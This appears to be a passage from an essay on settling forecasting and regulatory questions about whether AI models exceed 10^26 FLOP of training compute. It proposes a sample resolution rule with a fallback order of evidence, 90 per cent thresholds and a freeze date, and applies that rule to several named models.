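These definitions do not specify which version of the database to use, and a single revision could change the answer. Suppose the 2027 entries include one model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, three at 8 × 10^25 and six at 3 × 10^25. The cut-off is 5 × 10^25, so four models qualify, including the largest. If the developer then reveals that the largest used only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off falls to 2 × 10^25 and all ten qualify, so a forecast of four that was correct before the revision would now be badly wrong.

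A source can also disappear. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report large clusters and training runs. Anyone who had planned to use those reports to settle a question would have needed another source. A developer can stop disclosing its compute, as AI21 Labs did in 2025, and a badly written rule might then apply the developer's last disclosed figure to a newer model.

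### A sample rule

The following rule is for the question "Will a named developer release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 31 December 2027?"

1. **Scope.** The total includes pretraining and post-training, along with the training of any base model. It excludes synthetic data, teacher models and experiments. The model must be available to customers or the public by the closing date.
2. **Fallback order.** Use the developer's figure or limit for that specific model. If there is none, use a count of operations from published facts, then a hardware estimate with evidence for both the chips and the length of the run, then benchmark scores compared with models no more than six months older. Skip a method if its 90 per cent range is wider than a factor of three either way, unless no other method does better. A lower method can't overrule a higher one.
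3. **Intervals.** Answer yes if there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and no if there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't. Use the analysts' own range if they gave one, and otherwise Epoch AI's confidence grade.
4. **Freeze date.** Consider evidence published by 30 June 2028 and save a copy of it that day. Later revisions don't change the answer.
5. **Lost source.** If Epoch AI stops publishing, use its last saved entry for the model. If it has no entry, three people named in advance apply the same order to the public evidence.
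6. **Unresolved.** If neither answer reaches 90 per cent, cancel the question and publish the estimated probability.

When only a grade is available, the third point gives these limits, assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

| Grade | No, if the estimate is below | Yes, if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^26 |
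| Speculative | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The next table applies the rule to six existing models, as if the freeze date were in December 2026. The last column shows the result of simply comparing a public estimate with 10^26.

| Model | Evidence the rule would use | Sample rule | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reported chips and dates: 1.2 to 4.0 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic: below the 10^26 class | No | No |
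| GPT-4.5 | Chips and length of run: 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | Epoch AI: 4.64 × 10^26, partly from the cluster | Yes if graded Confident, unresolved if Likely | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Epoch AI: 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Unresolved | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nesov: first 3 × 10^26, then 7.3 × 10^25 | Unresolved | Yes before Anthropic's disclosure, no after it |

The rule changes the answer for GPT-4.5 because it ranks hardware evidence above benchmark scores. It leaves Opus 4.6 open because Anthropic's statement about "most" of its 2026 models doesn't establish the figure for any particular one. The analysts' range should come before the grade because GPT-4's Speculative grade alone would leave its case unresolved.

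Two or three unresolved cases out of six is a lot. Lowering the required probability from 90 to 70 per cent would settle more of them but would also produce more wrong answers. Another option is to score forecasters against the estimated probability instead of cancelling the question. With Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and its Speculative grade, Opus 4 would count as 58 per cent yes. But forecasters would then partly be predicting the analysts' uncertainty.

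The rule also requires one model to pass on its own. If a developer had three models, each with a 40 per cent chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, the chance that at least one did would be 78 per cent if the errors were independent. If all three estimates depended on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 40 per cent. People settling a question rarely know how independent the errors are.

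A regulator could use most of the same rule, but it can't cancel a legal duty because the evidence is unclear. If the result is unresolved, it could demand the training records and presume that the law covers the model until the provider produces them. This would put the burden of missing evidence on the provider, which is best able to supply it and can usually do so easily.
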